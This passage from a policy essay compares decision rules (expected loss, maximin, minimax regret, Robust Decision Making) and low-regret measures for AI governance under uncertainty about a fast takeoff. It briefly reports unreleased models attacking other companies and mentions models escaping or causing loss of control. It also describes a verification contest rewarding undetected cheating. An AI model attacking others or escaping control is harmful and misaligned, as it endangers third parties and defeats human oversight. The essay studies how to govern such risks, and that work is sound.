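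For AI, this suggests that withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses already use will usually do more harm than briefly delaying one they have never had. But the advantage of acting before use begins shrinks as the delay grows. American regulators approved insulin from genetically modified bacteria in 1982. If the 1974 pause had lasted ten years, patients would have waited much longer for it, most of them without knowing what they were missing.

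The record gives stronger support to the claim that societies can fail to act on a warning, which is also a problem for resilience-first policy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's slow spread to give people time to adapt. Asbestos and leaded petrol also spread slowly, and governments had most of a century to respond but did not use it. Companies that profited from the products disputed the evidence or paid for the research, and workers and children were harmed. Gradual change helps only if someone has both the evidence and the power to act. This strengthens the case for the independent audits and incident reporting that both camps support, whichever forecast is right.

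### Hindsight, selection and speed

Knowing how a decision turned out makes it hard to judge fairly the people who made it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when they tried to ignore what they knew. The same bias makes the asbestos warning of 1898 look more conclusive than it was, and Ford's decision look more foolish.

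The choice of cases creates a different bias. Asbestos became famous because it killed so many people, and swine flu because the government's campaign was so public. Books are much less likely to cover a warning that a regulator quietly acted on, at little cost and with good results, or a useful product that a company abandoned because of an early rule. The worst possible underreaction is also missing, because no one would survive to record it. This matters for an argument about permanent loss, because a record drawn only from societies that survived will make underreaction look more survivable than it may be.

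No past case measures the chance of a fast takeoff or the harm it would do. Asbestos and lead did not improve themselves, and people who understood the danger could stop mining asbestos and adding lead to petrol. The harm built up over decades, so a late ban still protected the next generation. Pick-upau's *The Cost of Ignoring the Warning Signs* reports a warning from the European Environment Agency that societies now adopt technologies faster, and that risks may spread before people recognise them. A takeoff lasting a year or two would be a much more extreme version of that problem, and the agency's two volumes do not show how well a government would cope.

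The swine flu campaign is the closest of these cases to the speed of a fast AI takeoff. Congress and the president approved the money about nine weeks after the CDC identified the virus, far faster than most of the lead times for AI policy. Mass vaccinations still did not begin until October 1976, nearly eight months after the discovery. That delay would take up more than 40 per cent of an 18-month takeoff, and officials in 1976 already knew how to make a vaccine and had companies to produce it and health departments in every state to deliver it.

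## Choosing a decision rule when the odds are disputed

Past cases don't supply a probability for a fast takeoff, and the range of 5 to 40 per cent reached earlier is wide enough that careful people can want different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates altogether. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on how actions lead to results, or on how much the results matter. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and two people who accept the same facts can choose different policies because they follow different rules.

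### Three policies and two futures

Suppose a government can choose among three policies. *Resilience only* strengthens society's defences without restricting AI developers. *Preparation with triggers* adds expert staff, emergency plans and restrictions that take effect only if a trigger, an observable condition fixed in advance, is met. *Early restriction* limits the most powerful AI immediately. The table gives an invented loss for each policy in each future, and the expected loss at four probabilities of a fast takeoff.

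| Policy | Loss if AI is normal | Loss in a fast takeoff | Expected loss at 5% | At 20% | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Preparation with triggers | 2 | 60 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 36.8 |
| Early restriction | 25 | 40 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 34.0 |

Preparation has the same figures as the cheap hedge introduced with the break-even formula, and early restriction has the same figures as the expensive but very useful one. Restriction looks worse when preparation is also an option. It is a better choice than resilience alone if a fast takeoff is more than about 29 per cent likely. Compared with preparation, it loses another 23 units in a normal world and saves only another 20 in a fast takeoff, so the threshold rises to about 53 per cent.

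### Choosing the lowest expected loss

Someone who follows expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome under a policy by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the policy with the best total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces some of the central ideas of decision theory to the 1700s. In the example, a resilience-only policy has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 5 per cent. Preparation has the lowest expected loss from there to about 53 per cent, and restriction does above that.

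Preparation is therefore the best choice anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent, so a government that accepts this range does not need to agree on a number within it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of situation "bounded uncertainty" in *‘We simply do not know’*. In his example, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say how likely any point in that range is, but the regulation is clearly worth having.

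Narayanan and Kapoor would accept neither the range nor the losses in the table. The rule is only as reliable as these numbers, and people who disagree about AI dispute nearly all of them.

One way to avoid choosing a probability is to treat every future as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. With two futures at 50 per cent each, preparation has the lower expected loss, 31 against 32.5 for restriction. But if someone lists a fast takeoff led by the United States and one led by China as separate futures, two of the three futures are fast takeoffs, and the chance of a fast takeoff rises to two thirds. Restriction then has the lower expected loss, 35 against about 41, without any new evidence about AI. This example supports Sunstein's view that the principle is essentially arbitrary.

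### Tiny chances of vast loss

Expected utility theory has a further problem when a possible loss is enormous. If the fast-takeoff losses in the table were 10,000 times as large and the losses in a normal world stayed the same, restriction would have a lower expected loss than preparation whenever the chance of a fast takeoff was above about 1 in 8,700. A policymaker who was 99.9 per cent sure that AI was a normal technology would still have to restrict it.

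Philosophers who count everyone who might ever live easily reach losses of this size, because extinction would prevent so many lives. Shulman and Thornley accept that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes, but they reject this argument for doing so. They say it "overshoots" because it would also require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for a small reduction in risk. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher spending.

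Their solution limits the size of the loss by valuing it as a government would value other threats to its citizens. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones may find that arbitrary. An alternative is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but then a company could get a large risk ignored by dividing it into many small ones.

Vast losses also make the calculation extremely sensitive to whether a policy works. If restriction backfired and the loss in a fast takeoff was 800,000 instead of 400,000, no probability of a fast takeoff would justify choosing it over preparation. At this scale, a policy's losses in a normal world hardly matter, so the choice depends almost entirely on which policy does more good in a fast takeoff, where evidence is scarcest.

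Possible gains can be as lopsided as possible losses. Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, warns that regulation might prevent "miracles", which have a small or unknown chance of bringing extraordinary benefits. One example would be an AI system that stopped a devastating pandemic. An advocate who considers only the remote catastrophes will always find a case for restriction.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

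In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes the most detailed attempt to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to this problem. He imagines a society that faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of years and can spend part of its income during that period to reduce the risk. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

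His baseline assumptions are:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An American life is worth $10 million, as regulators commonly assume, which is about 180 times yearly consumption per person.

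If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If η is a cautious 0.01, δ is 1 per cent and V is 180, the right side is 0.018, which implies spending a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

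In the full model, the best share of GDP to spend is much higher, at 15.8 per cent every year for ten years under the baseline assumptions. That spending would lower the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 per cent, and giving modest weight to one future generation raises it to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent, and spending at least 1 per cent was justified in about two thirds of the runs. One per cent is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to Gilson (2026).

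About a third of the runs justified spending nothing. At the baseline, the lives that spending could save are worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. Each year's GDP spent would remove half the removable risk, and the spending lasts ten years. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 by 10 gives 3, and roughly speaking, any spending is worthwhile only if this product is above 1. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and the best choice would be to spend nothing. A very small chance of a terrible outcome therefore doesn't automatically justify spending in Jones's model, because he puts a finite value on lives and assumes that safety spending is far from perfectly effective.

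The two camps would disagree about Jones's result because they disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10 per cent chance, and extinction a 10 per cent chance if one occurs, arrives at Jones's 1 per cent risk of extinction. If they instead gave a fast takeoff a 1 per cent chance, the risk would be 0.1 per cent, and they should spend nothing under the baseline assumptions.

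Jones has no good data on how well safety spending works, so his simulations explore his guesses about it. The model also assumes that more spending never raises the risk. That is reasonable for most safety research but not for a licensing system, so his figures should not be used to justify restrictions of the same cost.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares Jones's result with American spending on asteroid defence, which is meant to prevent another kind of extinction. She estimates from this spending that the government acted as if each life was worth about $0.75 million over ten years, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. One reason may be that the country that deflects an asteroid pays the whole cost while every country benefits. Other countries could likewise leave AI safety to the United States, or even take more risks if it slowed down. Given this comparison,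 no government is likely to spend 8 per cent of GDP on AI safety soon. That doesn't show that Jones's figure is too high, because governments may spend too little on asteroid defence.

### Guarding against the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities. Under maximin, the policymaker chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. In the example, the worst losses are 100 for resilience only, 60 for preparation and 40 for restriction, so the policymaker chooses restriction.

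The main defect of maximin is that restriction would still be the maximin choice if the loss in a normal world rose from 25 to 39, or if everyone agreed that the chance of a fast takeoff was one in a million. Sunstein calls maximin, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to leave people worse off.

He does think maximin can make sense in special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls set out three: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst result of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates them with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second gamble is plainly wiser, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of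 being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, or people could use maximin to justify precautions against any disaster they could imagine.

A fast takeoff could meet the condition about unacceptable results, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting would help meet the one about probabilities. The condition about gains is hard for early restriction to meet because, as Sunstein writes, eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Preparation comes much closer, since it sacrifices little in a normal world. But he points out that the advice is then nearly trivial, because almost anyone would give up a little to avoid a possible catastrophe.

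Sunstein also warns that Gardiner and the social theorist Jon Elster applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, examples that now look badly out of date. The record of Germany's reactor closures lends some support to his warning.

Sunstein tries to keep the useful part of maximin in his own principles. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejected the strong version of precaution, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Regulation has risks of its own, so a government that followed this version consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) proposes a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gives two practical reasons besides uncertainty. People sometimes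 underestimate the value of avoiding a small chance of an enormous loss, and politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.

The principle supports taking the danger of a fast takeoff seriously, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or which precautions to choose. His companion principle for irreversible harm, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is more specific. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Preparation with triggers fits this principle well because the government pays 2 units now and keeps the ability to restrict AI if the evidence changes, as long as it can still act in time.

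### Minimising regret

Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst cases. He suggested looking at regret, the gap between the result of the chosen policy and the best result any available policy would have produced in the circumstances that arose. Under minimax regret, the policymaker chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

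| Policy | Regret if AI is normal | Regret in a fast takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Preparation with triggers | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Early restriction | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Minimax regret selects preparation. Unlike maximin, it takes account of the 25 units that restriction would waste in a normal world. It also matches how people often judge governments afterwards, by asking how much better those governments could have done.

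The best-known weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the government rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a complete halt to AI development, with a loss of 70 in a normal world and 10 in a fast takeoff. The lowest available loss in a fast takeoff falls from 40 to 10, so the largest regret rises to 50 for preparation and 30 for restriction. The government rejects the halt because its largest regret is 70, but now chooses restriction over preparation, although neither policy has changed. An advocate of restriction could exploit this by proposing an extreme option.

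Minimax regret also doesn't avoid probabilities as fully as it seems to. With only two policies and two futures, it always leads to the same choice as treating the futures as equally likely. Suppose the government had to choose between resilience only and restriction. Resilience only has a regret of 60 in a fast takeoff, and restriction has a regret of 25 in a normal world, so minimax regret would favour restriction. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 10 per cent likely would have good reason to object, because restriction has the lower expected regret only if that probability is above 29 per cent.

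Climate researchers have used the rule on a much larger scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 model worlds. They worked out the best policy for each world, then tested each of those policies in all 100 and measured the regret each time.

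The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached net zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that treated all the models as equally likely. The researchers also ranked policies by average regret, which gives less weight to the worst cases, and the top-ranked policy still reached net zero in 2050.

Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting too little by the same amount, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. In most of the worst cases, warming permanently slowed economic growth.

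Rennels and colleagues calculate the asymmetry in the asymmetric-cost argument from many models instead of assuming it. AI policymakers could use the same method, but they don't have 100 published models of AI takeoff to apply it to. The study also had far fewer models for the cost of cutting emissions than for climate damage, so it could have missed some ways fast cuts could go wrong. A similar study of AI might easily describe the catastrophe in detail but treat the harm from restrictions as a single number. The climate policies in the study also stayed fixed as new evidence came in, and the same design would put preparation with triggers at a disadvantage.

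### Deciding which futures to consider

All these rules start from a list of possible futures, and Dominitz and Manski argue that intelligence matters most in making a realistic list. Their paper is mainly about whether AI will become better than people at dealing with missing data. A doctor who gives a patient one drug, for example, never sees how that patient would have done on another. A larger study has the same gap, so researchers need either a different kind of data or an assumption, and stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI based on current machine learning will solve this problem better than people do, and on that basis they warn against expecting superintelligence soon.

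The argument about missing data is weak evidence against a fast takeoff. AI researchers can often retrain a model with one setting changed and see what difference it makes, so automating their work might not require much progress on missing data. The argument applies better to governments, which will never observe what would have happened under the policy they rejected, even with a superintelligent adviser.

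Dominitz and Manski describe two errors in listing possible futures: leaving out realistic ones, which shows "incredible certitude", and including far too many, which ignores what people already know. If a government removes the fast takeoff from the example, the resilience-only policy is best under every rule. Suppose instead that it adds a future in which AI is normal but officials use restrictive powers to entrench themselves, with losses of 0 for resilience only, 10 for preparation and 90 for restriction. The worst loss from restriction is now 90, so preparation is the best policy under maximin.

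This change doesn't require anyone to state a probability, but deciding that a future is realistic enough to include is a rough judgement of probability. Gardiner's condition that a threat must be credible requires the same kind of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor can refuse to estimate the probability of a fast takeoff, but they still have to decide whether to plan for it.

### Robust Decision Making

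Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for people who can't agree on a forecast but still have to agree on a plan. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe Robust Decision Making as an analysis that runs backward. It starts with a proposed plan and looks for the futures in which that plan would fail. It has four steps:

1. The people involved settle their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they are uncertain about.
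2. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure.
4. Everyone compares the remaining trade-offs, changes the policies if necessary, and tests them again.

A water agency in southern California used the method to test its 25-year plan. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan failed by costing at least 20 per cent more than expected. Most of these failures came from a combination of less rain, less of it reaching underground supplies, and climate change reducing imported water more than expected. A revised plan kept the same early investments, but the agency would check supply against demand every five years and correct the plan if the gap grew too wide. This version failed in about 30 of the futures, and people who doubted climate change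 could accept it too.

The method can also expose an unexamined assumption. When Congress considered renewing federal terrorism insurance in 2007, official analysts had assumed the government would give nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, and concluded the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND tested other assumptions and found the programme would save money under most of them.

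A simple version of the same reasoning shows what someone would have to believe about the three AI policies to prefer early restriction to preparation. If a fast takeoff is 20 per cent likely, the loss from restriction in a normal world alone adds 20 units to its expected loss, which is already more than preparation's total of 13.6. Restriction would therefore be the worse choice even if it prevented all harm in a fast takeoff. At 40 per cent, it would be better only if it reduced the loss in a fast takeoff from 40 to about 25.

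Robust Decision Making leaves people to choose between trade-offs. In the water case, the agency had to decide what counted as failure and how much difficulty it would accept to avoid it. The method also needs a model that connects actions to results. Engineers have usable models of rainfall and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of a society going through a fast takeoff, so running many simulations could give a false impression of knowledge.

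### When the disputed numbers matter more than the rule

Critics of nonproliferation would dispute the figure of 40 for the loss from restriction in a fast takeoff. If restrictions left society dependent on a few models and with weaker defences, the loss might be 80. Preparation would then have the smaller loss in both futures, with 60 against 80 in a fast takeoff and 2 against 25 in the other. Decision theorists call restriction a dominated option in this case, and Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that nobody should choose one. The government could therefore reject restriction without choosing a decision rule or estimating a probability.

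Supporters of restriction can dispute the numbers for preparation in the same way. If the warning signs appeared too late for the triggers to help, preparation might only reduce the loss in a fast takeoff from 100 to 95. The table shows which policy each rule would then favour.

| Rule | Original losses | Restriction loses 80 in a fast takeoff | Preparation loses 95 in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
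| Lowest expected loss, 20% chance of a fast takeoff | Preparation | Preparation | Resilience only |
| Lowest expected loss, both futures equally likely | Preparation | Preparation | Restriction |
| Maximin | Restriction | Preparation | Restriction |
| Minimax regret | Preparation | Preparation | Restriction |

With late triggers, preparation has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of a fast takeoff is between about 28.6 and 29.5 per cent, so in practice the government has to choose between the other two policies. The case for preparation depends more on designing triggers that work in time than on finding the right decision rule. The case for restriction depends on showing that it would do more good than preparation in a fast takeoff, and using a more cautious rule would not undo the harm if restriction backfired.

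### Narayanan and Kapoor's own criteria

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose replacing expected utility with two criteria, robustness and value pluralism. A measure is robust if it would at least do no harm if its assumptions proved wrong. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and it includes their principle about restricting freedom.

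Value pluralism is more a test of a policy's legitimacy than a rule for deciding under uncertainty. It counts heavily against early restriction, because people who expect AI to be a normal technology would lose freedom to prevent a danger they don't believe in. It counts less against a trigger policy, which restricts nobody until the agreed evidence appears. But people who fear a fast takeoff can also reasonably object to a policy that leaves them exposed to it, so value pluralism does not automatically favour a resilience-only policy.

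Robustness is closer to the other rules, and it shows that Narayanan and Kapoor accept hedging. Using it means considering what happens if one's assumptions are wrong, as a person buying insurance does. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and readiness to change course, all of which would be part of preparation. They reject compromise between the two views as a general approach but think it is healthy in research funding. They object to justifying restrictions with probabilities they consider baseless.

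Narayanan and Kapoor's test applies to one measure at a time, so a set of measures can each pass it and still be inadequate together. Better patching and a stronger free press would help, or at least do no harm, in a fast takeoff, but a government that adopted only measures like these could still suffer the loss of 100 in the table. Lempert and colleagues use the word "robust" for a whole strategy that performs well across many futures, and a resilience-only policy fails by that standard. Preparation does better, but a strict reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's test might exclude it because it does 2 units of harm in a normal world. They could avoid this odd result by allowing small downsides, which most of their own proposals have.

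Their support for open model releases, which they admit could be dangerous if AI turned out not to be normal, is the hardest position to defend under this test. Being ready to change course is a good answer for some of the measures that spread AI widely. A government can merge regulators again, and a company can withdraw a model that defenders use on the company's servers, but neither can recall published weights.

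Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restricting open releases also fails the robustness test, because it would concentrate the market and weaken defences if AI turned out to be a normal technology. But if both choices fail, the test gives no reason to prefer either, and supporting open releases requires a further judgement about how likely or how harmful each future is.

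## Sorting measures that help in either future

People who disagree about open releases can still support many of the same policies. A low-regret measure helps, or has little downside, in either future, and a government that adopts enough of them partly hedges its position without giving up much. But advocates tend to call whatever they already favoured low-regret, so there needs to be a test for which measures qualify.

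Scenario planning offers one. Its methods all judge a strategy in several plausible futures, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains, so nobody has to agree on a forecast first. Applied to AI policy, the procedure has four steps:

1. List many measures, including some that the people doing the sorting dislike.
2. Score each measure in every scenario, counting the harm it does as well as the good.
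3. Keep the measures that do well throughout.
4. Flag any measure that helps in one scenario and does harm in another.

The table gives invented scores for three imaginary measures in five futures, four of them gradual. The result depends on how the scores are combined.

| Measure | Score in each gradual future | Score in a fast takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Gamble | +3 | −5 | 1.4 |
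| Specialist | 0 | +10 | 2.0 |

Ranking measures by their average effect puts the gamble above the steady measure, even though the gamble does serious harm in a fast takeoff. Flagging measures that help in one future and do harm in another identifies this problem. But a rule that keeps only measures that do some good in every future would exclude the specialist measure, which has the highest average and never does harm.

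### Forty options and five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that advises European policymakers, has tried this with more than forty options. Its *AI Preparedness* tests them against five futures described in its earlier *The future of AI*. In Plateau, progress slows and open-weight models spread. In Big AI, progress continues at today's pace and a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, AI becomes a main front in the rivalry between the United States and China. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk pushes governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate their own research.

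Seven staff members scored every option independently. They rated its urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted where it would be especially valuable and where it might backfire. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to high confidence and top-ten votes. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a significant danger in a particular scenario, but could still keep it.

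Hiring AI experts at close to industry pay did well in almost every scenario. Governments need these experts to assess a takeoff, negotiate an agreement or regulate a dominant company. Britain recruited former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months, while the EU's AI Office mostly had to hire more junior people. Verification technology was rated essential in the Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios, important in Takeoff and less pressing in Plateau.

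CFG says the scores are subjective and only indicative. They look imprecise even within the report, which lists its six "very urgent" options twice, with different items each time. The summary includes hiring experts and making open models harder to misuse. The conclusion replaces these with simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over semiconductors.

The three-vote rule is a bigger weakness. If each of the seven evaluators had a 30 per cent chance of noticing that an option would backfire, at least one would notice about 92 per cent of the time, but three or more only about 35 per cent. Colleagues also tend to share blind spots, and these seven were partly judging ideas from their own organisation's research. One well-argued objection should be enough to flag an option.

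Expanding computing power may carry a danger that the evaluators missed. CFG wants special zones where companies can build data centres quickly, and calls them critical in the Takeoff scenario because Europe would need its own computing power. But automated research also runs on computing power, so adding more could speed up the takeoff. The effect might be small, since Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Still, the evaluators don't mention this risk in their notes on how each option performs, and they describe none of the twenty options as harmful in any scenario.

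An option can also do well in every future and still be hard to carry out. A unified European capital market made the list despite the worst possible ratings for difficulty and political tractability. CFG adds that the twenty options work as a system and that governments shouldn't adopt only some of them, although its scoring ignored dependencies between them. A measure that is useful only if several difficult reforms also succeed is not low-regret on its own.

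### Five conditions and 23 measures

The Institute for Progress began with conditions instead of scenarios. In August 2026 it asked how the United States should prepare for automated AI research, and required that any measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
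4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

The conditions about cost and the spread of AI keep C, the cost of a hedge in a normal world, low. The conditions about cautious developers and misuse guard against a negative B, where the hedge makes a fast takeoff worse. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they set such strict conditions partly because they are unsure whether deliberately slowing automated research would do more good than harm.

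Several of the 23 measures come with a price.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Use if AI is normal | Use in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger CAISI, the federal testing body, with 184 staff | At least $84 million a year | Tests models for cyber and biological risks | Tells senior officials what the newest models can do |
| An early warning system for pathogens | $80 million a year | Finds natural outbreaks sooner | Finds engineered ones sooner |
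| A small, highly secure data centre | $37–50 million | Runs sensitive government work | Makes a dangerous model harder to steal and less likely to escape |
| Hardware for testing verification technology | Perhaps tens of millions | Helps enforce ordinary chip rules | Makes an agreement between rivals possible to check |

The early warning system would sequence genetic material from travellers, wastewater and clinics, so it could detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Verification is the least developed of the four, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide. The Institute for Progress suggests a contest in which teams receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Prizes would go to teams that cheated undetected and to teams that proved another team had cheated.

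Together the four measures might cost $300 million in their first year, about 0.001 per cent of American GDP.

A larger CAISI would cost $420 million over five years. A policymaker who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5 per cent should pay for it if it would reduce the losses in a takeoff by about $8 billion, even if it did no good in a normal world. Its supporters still have to explain how it would reduce those losses.

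Other items fit the label less well. The Institute for Progress also wants the United States to build power stations and data centres faster, arguing that a longer lead over China would let American companies move computing power from automated research to safety. But these measures wouldn't make the companies do so. If the companies didn't, the extra computing power could bring on the takeoff that the rest of the list is meant to prepare for.

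### What both camps support, and what is law

The policy half of the joint essay in Asterisk contains a similar list. Besides disclosure, audits and more expertise in government, the two camps want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent researchers. They want developers to publish detailed reasons for believing their systems are safe. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and nobody should give today's AI autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

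People who worry about a secret intelligence explosion want to guard against it by getting information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to the public quickly. Both camps expect this openness to help even if no explosion happens.

Others have reached much the same conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research, who converged on "no-regrets" steps. The options that followed included independent testing, war games and trusted channels for companies to share information. This is mild evidence that the measures are sensible, though people also agree easily on measures that require little of them.

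Some American states have put parts of the list into law.

| Agreed measure | Enacted by December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety measures | California, New York, Illinois | No federal law |
| Incident reports | California, New York, Illinois | Some serious internal incidents fall outside the rules |
| Independent audits | Illinois | None due until 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | California, Illinois | A federal bill has been pending since May 2025 |
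| Watching for a secret intelligence explosion | Almost nothing | Companies need not disclose how far they have automated research |

Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law that requires outside audits. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini. The joint essay went further, calling for auditors to evaluate the AI systems themselves.

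Law firms describe whistleblower protection under New York's statute differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists it among the duties that Illinois, California and New York all impose, while DLA Piper describes it as taken from California's law and not from New York's.

Congress has passed no equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, which two Republican representatives proposed in July with Democratic support, would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In late November, Faisal still found no consensus bill (*Congress's Bipartisan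 AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

The biggest gap concerns harm from unreleased models, the danger most specific to a fast takeoff. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its unreleased models attacked other companies. Timing is also a problem, because Illinois requires no audit until 2028. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

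### Where the agreement ends

Four disputed policies show how far the sorting can go.

| Policy | If AI is normal | In a fast takeoff | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification technology | Small cost, some use | Helpful if ready in time | Whether governments would use it to restrict too much |
| Chip export controls | Some cost | Helpful or harmful | What the leading country does with its lead |
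| Licensing before release | Costly | Helpful or harmful | Whether it weakens other defences |
| Open-weight release | Helpful | Probably harmful | Whether defenders gain more than attackers, and whether the model itself is dangerous |

Verification comes closest to helping in either future. One method would record a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work its chips were doing, and another would rerun a small sample of its computations. Location checks on chips could also reduce smuggling and make it easier to sell chips to allies. The Institute for Progress argues that without better verification, an international agreement would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. People who distrust restrictions should like those even less than verification, even if it makes restrictions easier to impose.

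Chip controls are harder to score. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and leads it by about eight months. Tighter controls might raise the computing advantage to more than a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. In the best case, measures that also stopped Chinese companies from training on American models' answers could extend the lead to over two years. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months on safety without being overtaken, or it could keep racing with the chips that China didn't get. The controls have a positive B if it spends the time on safety and perhaps a negative B if it keeps racing.

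Licensing fails the test because it would do harm in a normal world and the two camps disagree about whether it would help in a fast takeoff. Open release fails because it would help in one future and do harm in the other. CFG recommends research on safeguards that survive when someone modifies a published model. If the research succeeded, open releases would carry less risk of misuse and governments would have less reason to ban them. Such safeguards may prove impossible, and they would do little about a model that was dangerous even without misuse, but both camps could support the research.

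The two sides can therefore agree on measures that produce information, expertise and defences, but they disagree on measures that affect who may have powerful AI or how fast companies may develop it.

### Testing the agreed measures in a fast takeoff

A list of measures that nobody objects to may also change very little, and the choice of scenarios can hide this. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that manages AI accidents well could overtake one that develops AI first. If one country gains 100 units from AI and loses 60 to accidents, it ends up behind one that gains 70 and loses 10. This is a good argument for resilience, but it rests on four intermediate futures and leaves out the most extreme ones.

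AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a more demanding test, in which anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story of how it makes the world better. At each step, they should ask what happens next and whether everyone is following their incentives. One example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In the story, an American company uses a model that may be misaligned to speed up its research fiftyfold, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't help with that choice.

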